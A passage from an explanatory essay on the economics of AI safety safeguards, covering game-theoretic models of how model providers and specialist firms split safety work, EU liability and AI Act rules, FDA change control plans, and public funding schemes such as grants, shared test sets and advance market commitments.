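Suppose a regulator requires the finished product to have a safety of at least 1.9 and holds the specialist responsible. The product already reaches 2, but the rule lets the provider do nothing and leave the specialist to supply all 1.9 units, which costs the specialist 3.61. The specialist's share of the revenue is 3.8, so it stays in business with a profit of 0.19. The provider's profit rises from 3 to 3.8, and the product's safety falls from 2 to 1.9.

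Without the rule, a provider that did nothing would have had a product at 1 and a profit of 2. The rule guarantees that the specialist will make up the difference, and Laufer and colleagues call the result backfiring. In this example, any floor between 1.5 and 2 on the specialist alone backfires, and a floor just above 1.5 does the most damage. If the floor is below 1.5, the provider earns more by not changing what it does.

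A floor above 2 does make the product safer, but at the specialist's expense. If the floor is F, the provider supplies only enough to keep the specialist from leaving the market:

p = F − √((1 − d)RF / e)

With a floor of 2.3, that is about 0.16. The table compares this with other rules.

| Rule | Provider supplies | Specialist adds | Product's safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
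| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist: 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.80 | 0.19 |
| Specialist: 2.3 | 0.16 | 2.14 | 2.3 | 4.58 | 0 |
| Provider: 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.40 |
| Provider: 1.2, specialist: 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.16 | 3.39 |
| Provider: 2, specialist: 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A safety floor of 1.2 on the provider alone makes the product safer, but the specialist collects most of the benefit and the provider loses slightly. If the regulator also requires the specialist to reach 2.3, the extra revenue leaves both firms better off than they would be with no rule. The two floors work because they enforce a promise the firms couldn't make to each other. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

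Even a lenient floor on the provider can prevent backfiring. If the specialist's floor is 1.9, a provider floor of 0.9 would be enough, even though that is less than the 1 the provider supplied before any rule. The provider would earn only 2.99 by stopping at 0.9, so it would go back to supplying 1.

With squared costs and safety as the only attribute, Laufer and colleagues prove more generally that some weak floor on the specialist backfires whenever both firms receive part of the revenue. They also prove that some pair of slightly higher floors makes both firms better off. The range of floors that backfire narrows as the provider's share shrinks. If the provider received 20% of the revenue in the example, only floors between 1.8 and 2 would backfire.

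The example also fixes the split at one half, whereas in the paper the firms bargain over it after they learn the rule. In one of the paper's cases, revenue is 1 per unit, the product's safety without a rule is 0.5, and the floor on the specialist is 0.49. The firms choose the split that maximises their combined profit, which raises the provider's share from 50% to about 88%. Because of this larger share, the provider cuts its effort only from 0.25 to 0.245. The product's safety still falls to the floor, and the specialist makes no profit. In the example with R at 4, the same bargaining would narrow the range of floors that backfire from 1.5–2 to about 1.76–2. The provider's effort therefore drops to zero in the example partly because the split is fixed.

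Laufer and colleagues also simulated almost 50,000 games in which the firms could invest in performance as well as safety. A safety floor could backfire there too, when it was just below the unregulated level and applied mainly to the specialist. Some of their other simulations made it more expensive for the same firm to work on both attributes, and the firms then divided the work. When the rule covered only one firm, that firm did the safety work and the other concentrated on performance. A rule can therefore determine which firm does the safety work as well as how much gets done.

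### Several specialists in competition

Tsoy's model has one provider and at least two specialists selling similar products. The provider invests in safety first. Each specialist then negotiates a fee for access to the model, decides how much to invest in safety, and competes for customers. Only the specialists face penalties or a damaged reputation after an accident.

Both sides make the model safer by collecting training examples. If the provider collects n and a specialist collects x, the specialist's product has the benefit of

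E = x + n^ρ

effective examples. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's examples are less relevant to the specialist's field. The specialist's own can take a lot of work. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2026), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, report that lawyers, other experts and engineers spent six months refining about 30,000 legal questions to train the legal assistant CoCounsel.

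More examples mean fewer accidents, but with diminishing returns. Let H be the profit a specialist would lose to accidents if E were 1, let λ be the cost of an example, and let β measure how quickly examples reduce accidents. The specialist chooses x to minimise H/E^β + λx, which gives it a target for E:

E* = (βH/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

The specialist collects enough examples to close the gap between the provider's contribution and the target, so x = E* − n^ρ, or nothing if the provider has already reached the target. Suppose H is 400 and λ and β are both 1, with examples counted in thousands. The target is then 20. If the provider contributes 6, the specialist adds 14, and if the provider contributes 12, the specialist adds 8. In Laufer and colleagues' game without a rule, the specialist would add the same amount in both cases.

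Competition pushes this target above the industry's most profitable level because a specialist with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, whose loss it ignores. If there are m specialists and γ measures how interchangeable their products are, from 0 to 1, their target exceeds the industry's best level by a factor of

[(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)]^(1/(1 + β))

With six specialists and γ = 0.75, the factor is 2. Each specialist aims for 20, while the industry would earn the most if they all aimed for 10.

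Counting what customers gain from lower prices raises the best level to about 18, but that still leaves out any harm to people who receive no compensation. Tsoy shows how to include this harm in an appendix. If it is as large as the specialists' own accident costs, and extra examples reduce it in the same way, the best level in this example is 25. Competing specialists, at 20, would then be doing more safety work than is best for their shareholders but less than is best for patients.

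Adding competitors doesn't lead each of them to do more safety work either, because each sells less. With three specialists instead of six, each would aim for about 24.

### Why the provider may do too little

In Tsoy's model, the provider earns its return on safety through the access fee, which gives it a share of what each specialist gains from using the model after paying for its own safety work. Suppose that share is half, ρ is also one half, and the provider's examples cost a quarter as much as the specialists'. If the provider collects n examples, each specialist saves √n by collecting fewer of its own. Six specialists save 6√n, and the provider receives half of that. It therefore chooses n = 36, which maximises 3√n − n/4. The firms' combined profit would be highest at n = 144, which maximises 6√n − n/4.

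The product is equally safe at both levels because the specialists fill the gap up to 20. But safety costs the firms 93 in total when the provider collects 36 and 84 when it collects 144. The specialists would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more. No one makes that deal because each specialist negotiates its own fee, and only after the provider has finished investing.

The provider's incentive to invest in safety grows with the number of customers, because one investment serves them all. In this example, the provider does all the safety work once there are 15 specialists. That result applies only to hazards its customers share. A fault in the way one hospital stores its prescriptions affects only that customer, so the provider could collect very little for fixing it.

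How much the provider collects also depends on how it charges. The figure of 36 assumes a subscription, which doesn't make each extra sale more expensive for the specialist. If the provider charged by usage, it would collect only about 19. According to Qian and colleagues, providers usually do charge by usage, both for running a model and for fine-tuning it on a specialist's data. A provider paid for fine-tuning might lose money by making its customers' safety work unnecessary. Neither Tsoy nor Laufer and colleagues include this incentive.

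Making the provider responsible for some accidents doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. Tsoy considers a regulator that moves part of the existing cost of accidents from the specialists to the provider. The provider recovers the money through higher fees, and both sides invest as much as before.

### Why the two models disagree about backfiring

In Tsoy's model, a floor on the specialists' products never reduces safety. If the floor is below 20 in the example, nothing changes, because the specialists were already aiming higher. If it is above 20, they collect more examples, and the provider doesn't cut back.

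Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues simplifying costs and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. But competition doesn't seem essential. A rule can backfire only if the specialist would otherwise leave the provider's gap unfilled and the provider loses nothing when the rule forces the specialist to fill it. Neither condition holds in Tsoy's model.

The specialists in Tsoy's model already do more when the provider does less, so a weak floor gives the provider no new guarantee. The provider also bears part of the cost of their extra work, through lower fees. Suppose the provider in the example stopped improving its model and n fell from 36 to the starting level of 1. It would save 8.75, but each specialist would have to collect 5 more examples and would negotiate a fee that was lower by 2.5. With six specialists, the provider would lose 15 in fees. In Laufer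 and colleagues' game, by contrast, the provider can leave all the work to the specialist without being paid less, because it receives a share of revenue before anyone's costs are deducted, and the firms agree on that share before it invests.

A variation on the first example, found in neither paper, shows that the form of payment alone can determine whether a floor backfires. The variation keeps the single specialist and the squared costs, but the firms agree on a fixed fee after the provider has invested, set to split the revenue left after the specialist's costs equally. The specialist now keeps all the extra revenue from its own work, so it adds 2. The provider still supplies 1, and the product reaches 3. Under a floor of 2.9, a provider that supplied nothing would force the specialist to spend much more, leaving less to split. The provider therefore does best to stay at 1, and no floor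 below 3 backfires.

Changing only the specialist's behaviour also prevents backfiring. If the specialist had a fixed target, as in Tsoy's model, but the firms kept their fixed split of revenue, the provider would do nothing even without a rule. The product would still reach the specialist's target, so a floor below that target would change nothing.

Real contracts have features of both models. A provider that posts one price for everyone won't lower it because one hospital supplier has to build a better checker, so the provider bears little of that cost, as in Laufer and colleagues' game. A large specialist that tests a finished model before negotiating can demand a discount for its faults, as in Tsoy's model. The first situation may be more common among small firms, which would make them more likely to be harmed by a weak rule. Neither paper tests its predictions against data on what firms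 spend.

### Free-riding depends on the hazard

Whether one firm's safety work replaces the other's also depends on the hazard. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes systems whose reliability depends on total effort from those where it depends on the lowest or highest individual effort. Both AI models add the two firms' efforts together, which suits some hazards better than others.

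In the earlier example, 40 doses were wrong in a year, 25 because the model misread a table and 15 because one ward entered late changes in a separate system. A specialist's checker that catches 80% of each kind prevents 20 table errors and 12 late-change errors. If the provider improves its model so that it misreads only five tables, the checker prevents four table errors but still 12 late-change errors. The provider's work makes the checker less valuable for misread tables, as in Tsoy's model. It doesn't change the checker's value for late changes, which is closer to Laufer and colleagues' assumption.

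Security is often a weakest-link problem. If attackers can steal patient records through either the provider's service or the specialist's software, they will choose whichever is easier. A specialist gains little by securing its own software while the provider's service is easy to attack. Once the provider fixes its service, the specialist's software becomes the weak point and is more worth securing, so the provider's effort encourages the specialist's instead of replacing it.

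A specialist can also free-ride completely by selling the provider's model as it is. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023), an earlier model of performance without safety rules, distinguishes such free-riders from contributors, which improve the model, and abstainers, which stay out of the market. A firm free-rides if it can profitably sell the unimproved model and the first small improvement would cost more than it would bring in. That never happens with the squared costs used above, because the first bit of safety is almost free. But a company may have to spend $2m on a medication checker before it prevents a single error. The company might therefore skip the checker entirely, even though the formula predicts that it would always add some safety.

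In the earlier model, even a provider free to dictate the revenue split may not want to take everything, because a specialist with a larger share does more work. If the specialist can make improvements at half the provider's cost, the provider would keep two-thirds of the revenue. If their costs were equal, the provider would keep all of it and the specialist would add nothing.

### What expected releases would change

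Neither safety model includes a future release, so in both the specialist decides as if today's AI model were the last. The calculations below add a future release to the two examples and are not results from either paper.

In Laufer and colleagues' example, suppose customers' payments are spread evenly over the product's life, and the specialist expects a new AI model to make its addition worthless halfway through. The specialist would earn half as much from each unit it adds, so it adds 0.5 instead of 1. If the provider still supplies 1, the product's safety before the release is 1.5 instead of 2. If half of the addition's value survived the release, the specialist would add 0.75, and if all of it survived, the release would make no difference. In this economic model, expected progress discourages safety work only by shortening its useful life, the effect that the arrival rate and carry-over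 share represent in the hospital example.

In Tsoy's model, a release can discourage safety work even if everything the specialist builds keeps working. Suppose the provider's contribution will rise from 6 to 16 halfway through the product's life, and that accidents cost the specialist 200/E in each half. It now chooses x to minimise

200/(6 + x) + 200/(16 + x) + x

The answer is about 10.7, compared with 14 if it expected no release. The product's safety is therefore 16.7 in the first half, instead of 20, and 26.7 in the second. Early customers get a less safe product because the release is expected to make it safer later.

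If the release never came, the specialist wouldn't make up the shortfall, because with only half of the product's life left, another example would cost 1 and save about 0.72. A wrong forecast at the start would therefore leave the product at 16.7 for the rest of its life.

The provider also has a reason to promise better models. If the specialist believes that a better model is coming, it expects to save about 3.8 on accidents and safety work. If the firms negotiate a single fee in advance for the whole period, the provider would receive half of that expected saving, whether or not it delivered the model. The specialist could protect itself by making part of the fee depend on the release, or by renegotiating when the model arrives.

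A proper model would need both firms' choices and at least two periods. Tewari's model has two periods but treats the future level of AI as random rather than chosen by a provider. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) comes closer, with a firm that adapts one provider's AI model and later chooses whether to keep it or switch to a competitor's. Learning about the first AI model makes it cheaper for the firm to adapt that provider's next one, so the share of its work that remains useful after a new release depends partly on whether it stays with the provider. A specialist that expected to switch would have less reason to build safeguards around its current AI model, even if it expected no improvement in AI.

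## Can liability and safety rules make firms build safeguards sooner?

In the hospital example, the firm bears half of the $4m of yearly harm that a $2m checker would prevent, and at an arrival rate of 1.2 it doesn't build the checker. It would change its mind if it bore more of the harm. The smallest share that makes building worthwhile is

s = (r + a) × I / B

With a discount rate of 10%, that is 1.3 × 2/4, or 65%, so the firm has to bear another $0.6m of harm a year.

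Bearing a larger share of the harm also affects a firm that hasn't launched yet. The drafting tool earns $3m a year and does $4m of harm without the checker, so launching it that way loses money once the firm bears more than 75% of the harm. The firm would then either build the checker or hold back the tool until a better model arrives.

### Europe's new liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. The new directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product, even if it runs in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that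 the law requires or that the public has a right to expect.

The discharge-summary company couldn't avoid liability just by warning that drafts may contain mistakes, because a warning doesn't make an unsafe tool safe. It also couldn't pay a patient less because a doctor approved the draft, since another party's oversight doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. It could escape liability by proving that even the most advanced knowledge available, not just its own, wouldn't have revealed the defect. That defence would probably fail, because researchers have documented omissions in AI summaries.

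Under the directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists or appears later, so the release of a later model can't by itself make an existing tool defective. But if the tool is already defective, the company is liable for the harm it causes, even if a better model is expected.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability for a defect that arose after the product went on sale. This exception doesn't apply to software the manufacturer still controls, so the company would be liable if a change of model introduced new omissions. It also doesn't apply if the defect comes from a lack of updates needed for safety. But the directive creates no duty to supply updates, and its explanation of this rule mostly concerns security flaws. A court might not treat a missing medication checker as a missing update, though it could still find the tool was defective from the start.

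The directive matters much less for AI in law and finance. It covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses. A person who loses her savings because an AI tool misread a contract would have to rely on other laws.

American product liability law varies by state, but many courts draw on the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement. Under it, someone who challenges a product's design must generally show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. For the discharge tool, the obvious alternative is the same tool with a checker. A claimant can show this more easily if a competitor already sells one, so claims become harder to win if every firm waits for the next model. The European test doesn't require an alternative design, though public expectations may also depend on what is on sale.

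### Who pays when a specialist adapts a provider's model

Under the European Union's directive, the specialist is liable for the whole product, including any defective component it built in. The model provider is liable too if its model was defective and made the product defective. An injured patient can claim the full amount from either. Whichever firm pays can then try to recover money from the other under national law.

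The provider is not liable if the defect comes from the specialist's design or instructions. If the model misreads a table that it should have read correctly, and a patient receives the wrong dose, she may have a claim against both firms. But if the dose is wrong because the tool never checked the hospital's late prescription changes, the fault is in the specialist's design, and the provider probably owes nothing. The specialist therefore bears most of the liability for hazards that only a domain-specific safeguard can catch.

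A special rule applies to small software companies. If a start-up sells its checker to a large maker of hospital records software, the two can agree that the larger firm won't recover compensation from the start-up. The patient keeps her full rights against both. Such an agreement makes it less risky to found a company that sells safeguards, and it gives the larger firm a reason to test what it buys. The start-up may need this protection because a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, can be defective simply for failing to do so.

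Dividing liability between the two firms may not change how much safety work they do, because in Tsoy's model the provider recovers any liability through higher fees. The directive is more likely to encourage investment in a checker by making the firms together pay for harm that patients now bear.

### Harm that never comes back to the firm

The firm would have to bear another $0.6m of harm a year before it built the checker. Suppose, as before, that the hospital bears $1m of the $2m that the firm escapes, and patients and their families bear the other $1m. The directive compensates only people, so the hospital would need another legal basis to claim its own losses. Under the directive alone, patients and their families would have to recover 60% of their uncompensated losses for the firm to build the checker.

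Patients may find it hard to recover that much. A patient normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Under the directive, the company must disclose relevant evidence, and a court must presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and she doesn't have to explain how the AI works. But none of this helps a patient who never learns that her summary omitted a drug. If half of the patients' losses came from omissions they never discovered, the firm would bear 62.5% of the total harm, just short of 65%, even if it fully compensated the rest.

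Disclosure could also make a company wary of keeping incident records, since a patient's lawyer might use them against it. But a company that stopped keeping them would lose its best evidence about which errors to fix, and it could still be liable for the harm.

Insolvency also limits liability. Suppose the $4m of expected yearly harm comes from a 10% chance of a $40m disaster, and the company has only $10m. It then bears at most a quarter of the expected harm, so it will build the checker only if the arrival rate is below 0.4. The directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent firms, which would help the patients but wouldn't give the company a reason to prevent the harm.

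Liability insurance can pay patients when the company can't, but it may weaken the company's incentive to prevent harm. If the premium is the same with or without a checker, preventing claims saves the company nothing. An insurer could restore the incentive by lowering the premium by the value of the claims the checker prevents, but it would first have to verify that the checker works, which is as hard for the insurer as for the hospital.

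Insurers can also refuse to cover AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. A wealthy company whose policy has this exclusion has more reason to build safeguards, because it must pay claims itself. But the exclusion adds little to what a company with few assets can lose, and patients harmed by its AI may get no compensation.

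### The AI Act's new deadlines

A minimum standard applies even if patients never discover that they were harmed. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets such standards for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The requirements include risk management, good training data, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They apply to listed uses such as hiring and education, and to AI in products that need outside safety approval, including many medical devices.

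The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. It moved the date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for medical devices and other regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The EU explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The delay also weakens liability. Under the product liability directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Until August 2028, a patient can't invoke this presumption for a breach of the AI Act's high-risk duties, though she could rely on existing medical device rules.

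A system already on sale when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. This gives a company a reason to launch before the deadline and then change the design as little as possible. If adding a medication checker in 2029 counted as a significant change, the company would have to bring the whole system up to the new standard. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A company that relies on a provider's model would also find it difficult to keep the same design, because providers typically withdraw a version about 16 months after its release.

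Product classification may also discourage safeguards. Under the amended Act, AI meant only for assistance or efficiency has no safety function, but a component meant to prevent risks to health does. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) explain in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* that software that informs treatment decisions also typically needs outside approval under medical device law. A checker that flags wrong doses fits both descriptions better than a tool that drafts paperwork. If regulators agreed, a company could take on high-risk duties by adding the checker. They might still classify the drafting tool as high-risk, since a component also counts if its failure endangers health.

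### Waiting for the law to change

A firm that expects a deadline to be delayed has another reason to put off building a safeguard. Suppose the discharge company must stop selling its tool unless it has a checker or a suitable new model by a certain date. At an arrival rate of 1.2 a year, building the checker leaves the firm $0.46m worse off. If the deadline moves back a year, there is a 70% chance that a suitable model arrives first, and the expected loss falls to $0.13m in today's money.

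Now suppose the deadline is close and lawmakers are debating that delay. If the company waits and the delay passes, it saves about $0.34m. If the delay fails, the company loses $0.5m in sales while it catches up. It should wait if it thinks the delay is more than 60% likely to pass. Waiting is a real option here, as in Pindyck's widget example, because the company will soon learn whether it needs to spend the money.

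European firms had to make this kind of guess in 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the European Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025, and it became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply. For those eight months, companies couldn't be sure whether the August deadline would hold. Those that had postponed their preparations gained from the delay and may be more inclined to wait next time.

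It is much less clear whether firms did postpone safeguards. Freyer and colleagues cite reports that manufacturers cancelled or delayed products because of the EU's medical device rules, but those reports concern the cost of existing rules and product launches, not safeguards. A better test would compare spending on AI testing before and after 19 November 2025, at firms that faced the August deadline and at similar firms that didn't. Even if spending fell, firms might have held back because the standards weren't finished and they didn't know how to comply, rather than because they expected a delay.

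Makers of medical AI do not yet know how far the Act will apply to them. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify which of the Act's duties it will limit because medical device law and other product laws already give equal protection. Freyer and colleagues add that lawmakers could still take medical devices out of the Act's main high-risk regime. A company therefore has good reason to put off paperwork that only one version of the law would require, but much less reason to put off a clinician-validated test set, which it would need under any version.

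### Approving updates in advance

Safety rules can also make a safeguard expensive to keep up to date. When a company changes the AI in a medical device, the device may need a new assessment. Freyer and colleagues report that the cost often leads European manufacturers to sell devices whose model never changes after launch. One of these researchers works for the device maker Philips, which stands to gain from lighter rules. However, *AEGIS*, an article on overseeing medical AI after approval, also finds that manufacturers generally keep their models fixed.

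The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has tried to reduce this cost with *predetermined change control plans*. A manufacturer submits the plan when it applies to sell the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer plans to make
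- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, including the results it must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks

Once the FDA has authorised a device and its plan for future changes, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it.

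*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the makers of Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a lung disease, used such a plan to update its AI. The new version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original and perform no worse than the previous version across groups of patients. The developers also had to keep any patient data used for training out of the final test.

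Such a plan could make a safeguard more worthwhile. Suppose the hospital checker needs a change every 16 months because the provider withdraws the old model, and each change requires a new application costing $1m. The firm would then build the checker only if releases that replace it arrived at a rate below about 0.5, compared with 0.9 without this cost. A plan that reduced the cost of each change to $0.2m would raise the limit to about 0.8, or to about 0.7 if preparing the plan added $0.2m to the initial cost.

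The plan also encourages the company to do its longest-lasting safety work early. To write the protocol, the company has to decide beforehand what counts as a safe update and how to test for it. For the discharge tool, that means agreeing on test cases with clinicians before launch. A company that expects frequent model changes has the most to gain from a plan, so it has the strongest reason to build the test set.

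*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found predetermined change control plans in 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. The FDA only issued its final guidance on these plans that December, so the figure may underestimate current use.

A change control plan helps only with changes that the manufacturer can foresee. Retraining the same model on data from more patients is easy to describe in advance, but replacing it with a provider's next general-purpose model is much harder to describe because that model may have new abilities and new faults. Freyer and colleagues make the same criticism of the EU's proposal to add such plans to its medical device rules. These plans could therefore be least useful for the kind of progress that leads firms to wait.

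### Do fixed rules lock in outdated safeguards?

Bengio and colleagues warn that early action can entrench ineffective measures, and this warning applies to detailed safety rules. Suppose a law required every discharge tool to have a separate medication checker. If a later model made wrong doses extremely rare, companies would still have to pay $2m for a checker that prevented little harm. A rule that required a doctor to read every draft could also outlast its usefulness.

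New rules can already be out of date when lawmakers write them. Freyer and colleagues point out that the EU's proposed classification of medical software follows international guidance from 2014. The classification is based on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software affects the decision. More recent guidance also covers how autonomous the software is, who uses it and how the manufacturer manages changes, all of which matter for AI.

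The usual reply is that a rule can require an outcome and leave the method to the firm. For example, a rule could limit how often a summary contains a wrong dose, and the firm could meet the limit with a checker, a better model or a change in how the hospital records prescriptions. If nothing worked yet, the firm would have to hold back the tool. It could still expect the next model to solve the problem, but patients wouldn't bear the risk in the meantime.

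A European Union rule of this kind has applied since 2 December 2026. It bans AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. The accompanying explanation suggests methods such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output, but doesn't require any of them. The measures must keep up with the state of the art, so a provider can't rely indefinitely on a filter that was good enough in 2026.

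Supporters of outcome rules tend to understate how hard they are to apply. Someone has to decide how to measure the outcome, and omissions are hard to count because nobody sees them. A small company may prefer a clear list of steps to a broad demand for "accuracy" that it can't be sure it has met. The AI Act's high-risk duties are fairly broad, and companies were waiting for technical standards to clarify what the duties meant in practice. The EU postponed the duties partly because those standards were late. A rule flexible enough to last can therefore give firms another reason to wait, at least until regulators explain how they will test compliance.

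Regulators could combine the two approaches by setting the required outcome in law and publishing a method that firms may use to achieve it. A small company could follow the published method, while a company with a better one could prove that it achieves the same outcome. The published method would still need regular updates, but an outdated one would no longer stop firms from using something better.

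### Should the rules apply to specialist firms?

A safety rule could apply to the model provider, the specialist or both. Williams and colleagues argue that rules for providers will be necessary, and that rules for the specialists that adapt their models may also be justified. A specialist can make a model more dangerous by improving its abilities or weakening its protections, sometimes unintentionally. The provider can't predict every such change. If it had to prevent them all, it might restrict its customers so heavily that useful products never appeared.

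The case against regulating specialists is mainly practical. They are numerous, spread across many countries, and often know little about the underlying model, and their products have little in common. The cost of compliance also falls hardest on small firms. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend starting with voluntary guidance and rules for providers, while watching for cases where specialists can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. In those cases, a regulator could require specialists to test the modified model and report incidents.

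They are mainly concerned with dangers that a model provider can often address, such as a firm undoing a model's refusal to help with chemical weapons. The case for regulating specialists is stronger for domain-specific safeguards, because no rule for model providers would ensure that a discharge tool checks one hospital's late prescription changes. The large number of specialists is also less of a problem if each field has its own regulator, as medical devices already do.

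A regulator would still need to set duties for both the specialist and the provider, since a weak standard for the specialist alone can lead the provider to do less. The regulator could also reduce the burden on small firms without lowering safety standards. The amended AI Act gives small firms simpler paperwork and smaller fines but, as White & Case notes, leaves many of the substantive requirements in place. For a small discharge-summary company, cheaper paperwork would leave more money for the checker, but smaller fines would also give it less reason to build one.

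## Can public funding, portability and platform rules make safeguards worth building?

Liability makes the firm bear more of the harm. A government can also lower a safeguard's cost to the firm or help the safeguard last longer. At an arrival rate of 1.2, the hospital checker is worth $0.46m less to the firm than its $2m cost. A $0.46m subsidy would just close the gap, and so would a design that kept 25% of the checker's value through each release.

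The firm is indifferent between the two, but society's gains differ. The subsidised checker is worth $3.08m to society, a net gain of $1.08m. The longer-lasting one is worth $4m, a net gain of $2m before any extra design cost, so it is the better choice if the design adds less than $0.92m. The firm won't pay extra for a design that only lets it break even. But if half the value survived each release, the checker would be worth $2.86m to the firm, which could then spend up to $0.86m on the design without help.

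A better design would keep the checker useful if the new model only laid out its drafts differently, but not if it no longer made the errors. A subsidy works in both cases. But in this example the checker isn't worth building at all when the arrival rate is above 1.9, and a government that misjudges the rate could end up subsidizing it anyway.

### Grants and shared test sets

Some of the taxpayers' money spent on grants will go to firms that didn't need it. Suppose ten firms apply for $0.46m each. Six expect 0.4 suitable releases a year and would build anyway, while four expect 1.2 and wouldn't. The government spends $4.6m and gets four extra checkers, at $1.15m each. Society still gains about $4.3m from those four, before counting the cost of raising the taxes. To find out whether the scheme worked, the government could count the working checkers two years later among firms that narrowly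 won a grant and firms that narrowly missed one.

A shared test set can be cheaper than grants because many firms use the same one. If agreeing on test cases with clinicians costs each firm $0.5m of its $2m, a public set that replaced this work would lower each firm's cost to $1.5m, and all ten firms would build at a rate of 1.2. Even a $1m public set would cost far less than ten grants. In practice, each firm would still need some cases from its own hospitals, so the saving would be smaller.

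The UK government already funds test sets of this kind. Its *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets* competition requires each winner to deliver an open dataset, a protocol for using it and complete testing software that outsiders can run. Winners must also produce a full dataset and state its licence and how to access it, so access to some cases could presumably be restricted. That would help, because developers can train their models on published answers.

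Upkeep is harder to fund than creation. The UK government's *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme*, which covers assurance among other areas, pays to create an asset and bring it into first use, but not for routine running costs. A medical test set needs new cases as models improve and hospitals change their drugs and records, and someone has to pay doctors to write them. The best evidence that a shared test set works would be that tools scoring higher on it also make fewer errors on wards.

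### What Britain's assurance fund has bought

AI assurance means testing an AI system and producing evidence about whether it can be trusted. Outside firms often do this work. In September 2025 the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* promised an £11m fund for new assurance methods, with a first round of applications in spring 2026.

Most of that money appears to have gone to one organisation. On 21 January 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed a £10.5m contract with the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's measurement institute, to run a Centre for AI Measurement until March 2030. DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), records that the department awarded the contract without competition, on the grounds that there was no reasonable alternative supplier. NPL called the centre a cornerstone of the fund,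 and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes it as part of the £11m. If the whole contract came from the fund, about £0.5m was left for other organisations.

The centre held its official launch on 10 November 2026. In the invitation, *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, NPL told guests they would hear about "future funding and support opportunities", so companies hoping for money to build tools were apparently still waiting. The contract requires at least three research outputs a year, and at least three joint research projects or industry events in total. NPL could meet those targets even if no new safeguard reached a hospital. Counting the tools that companies released with the centre's help, and the errors those tools caught, would be a much better measure of whether the money had worked.

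Public funding could reasonably go to measurement first, because subsidising more tools before anyone can tell the good ones from the bad would waste money. The UK government admits that the quality of assurance products is unclear, and cites a World Privacy Forum report that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Assurers also lack common standards. In June 2026 an industry body launched a consortium with government support to write a code of ethics and a skills framework, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), and the sector still had no agreed list of the skills an assurer needs.

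Other British grants are too small to change a decision like the one about the hospital checker. In January, RAI UK (2026), a research programme on responsible AI, divided nearly £200,000 among 11 projects, or about £18,000 each. A grant of that size can bring a hospital and a university together, but it would cover little of a $0.46m shortfall.

### Promising to buy

A grant pays for the attempt whether or not the checker works, but a buyer could instead pay only for a working checker. The firm needs another $0.6m a year to make building worthwhile. If the payments stop when a release makes the checker redundant, they are worth 0.6/1.3, or $0.46m, on average, which is the same as the cost of the subsidy.

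The firm, however, has to spend its $2m first. Once it has, the buyer can push for a lower price, knowing that the firm can't get its money back. Economists call this the *hold-up problem*, and a firm that sees it coming may never build. An *advance market commitment* is a binding promise, made before the firm invests, to buy or subsidise a product that meets a set standard. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) models these commitments as a solution to hold-up and finds that the best design depends heavily on how close the product is to being ready.

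The main precedent is the funding of a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5bn. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) explains that a manufacturer signed a ten-year contract to supply poor countries at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return it received a share of the fund equal to the share it would supply of the 200 million doses expected to be needed each year. In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, which entitled each to 15% of the fund, or $225m, as a top-up on its early sales.

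Linking the fund to capacity was important because, with a simple top-up per dose, a single manufacturer could have collected the whole $1.5bn from a small factory. Building a larger one would only have brought the money in sooner.

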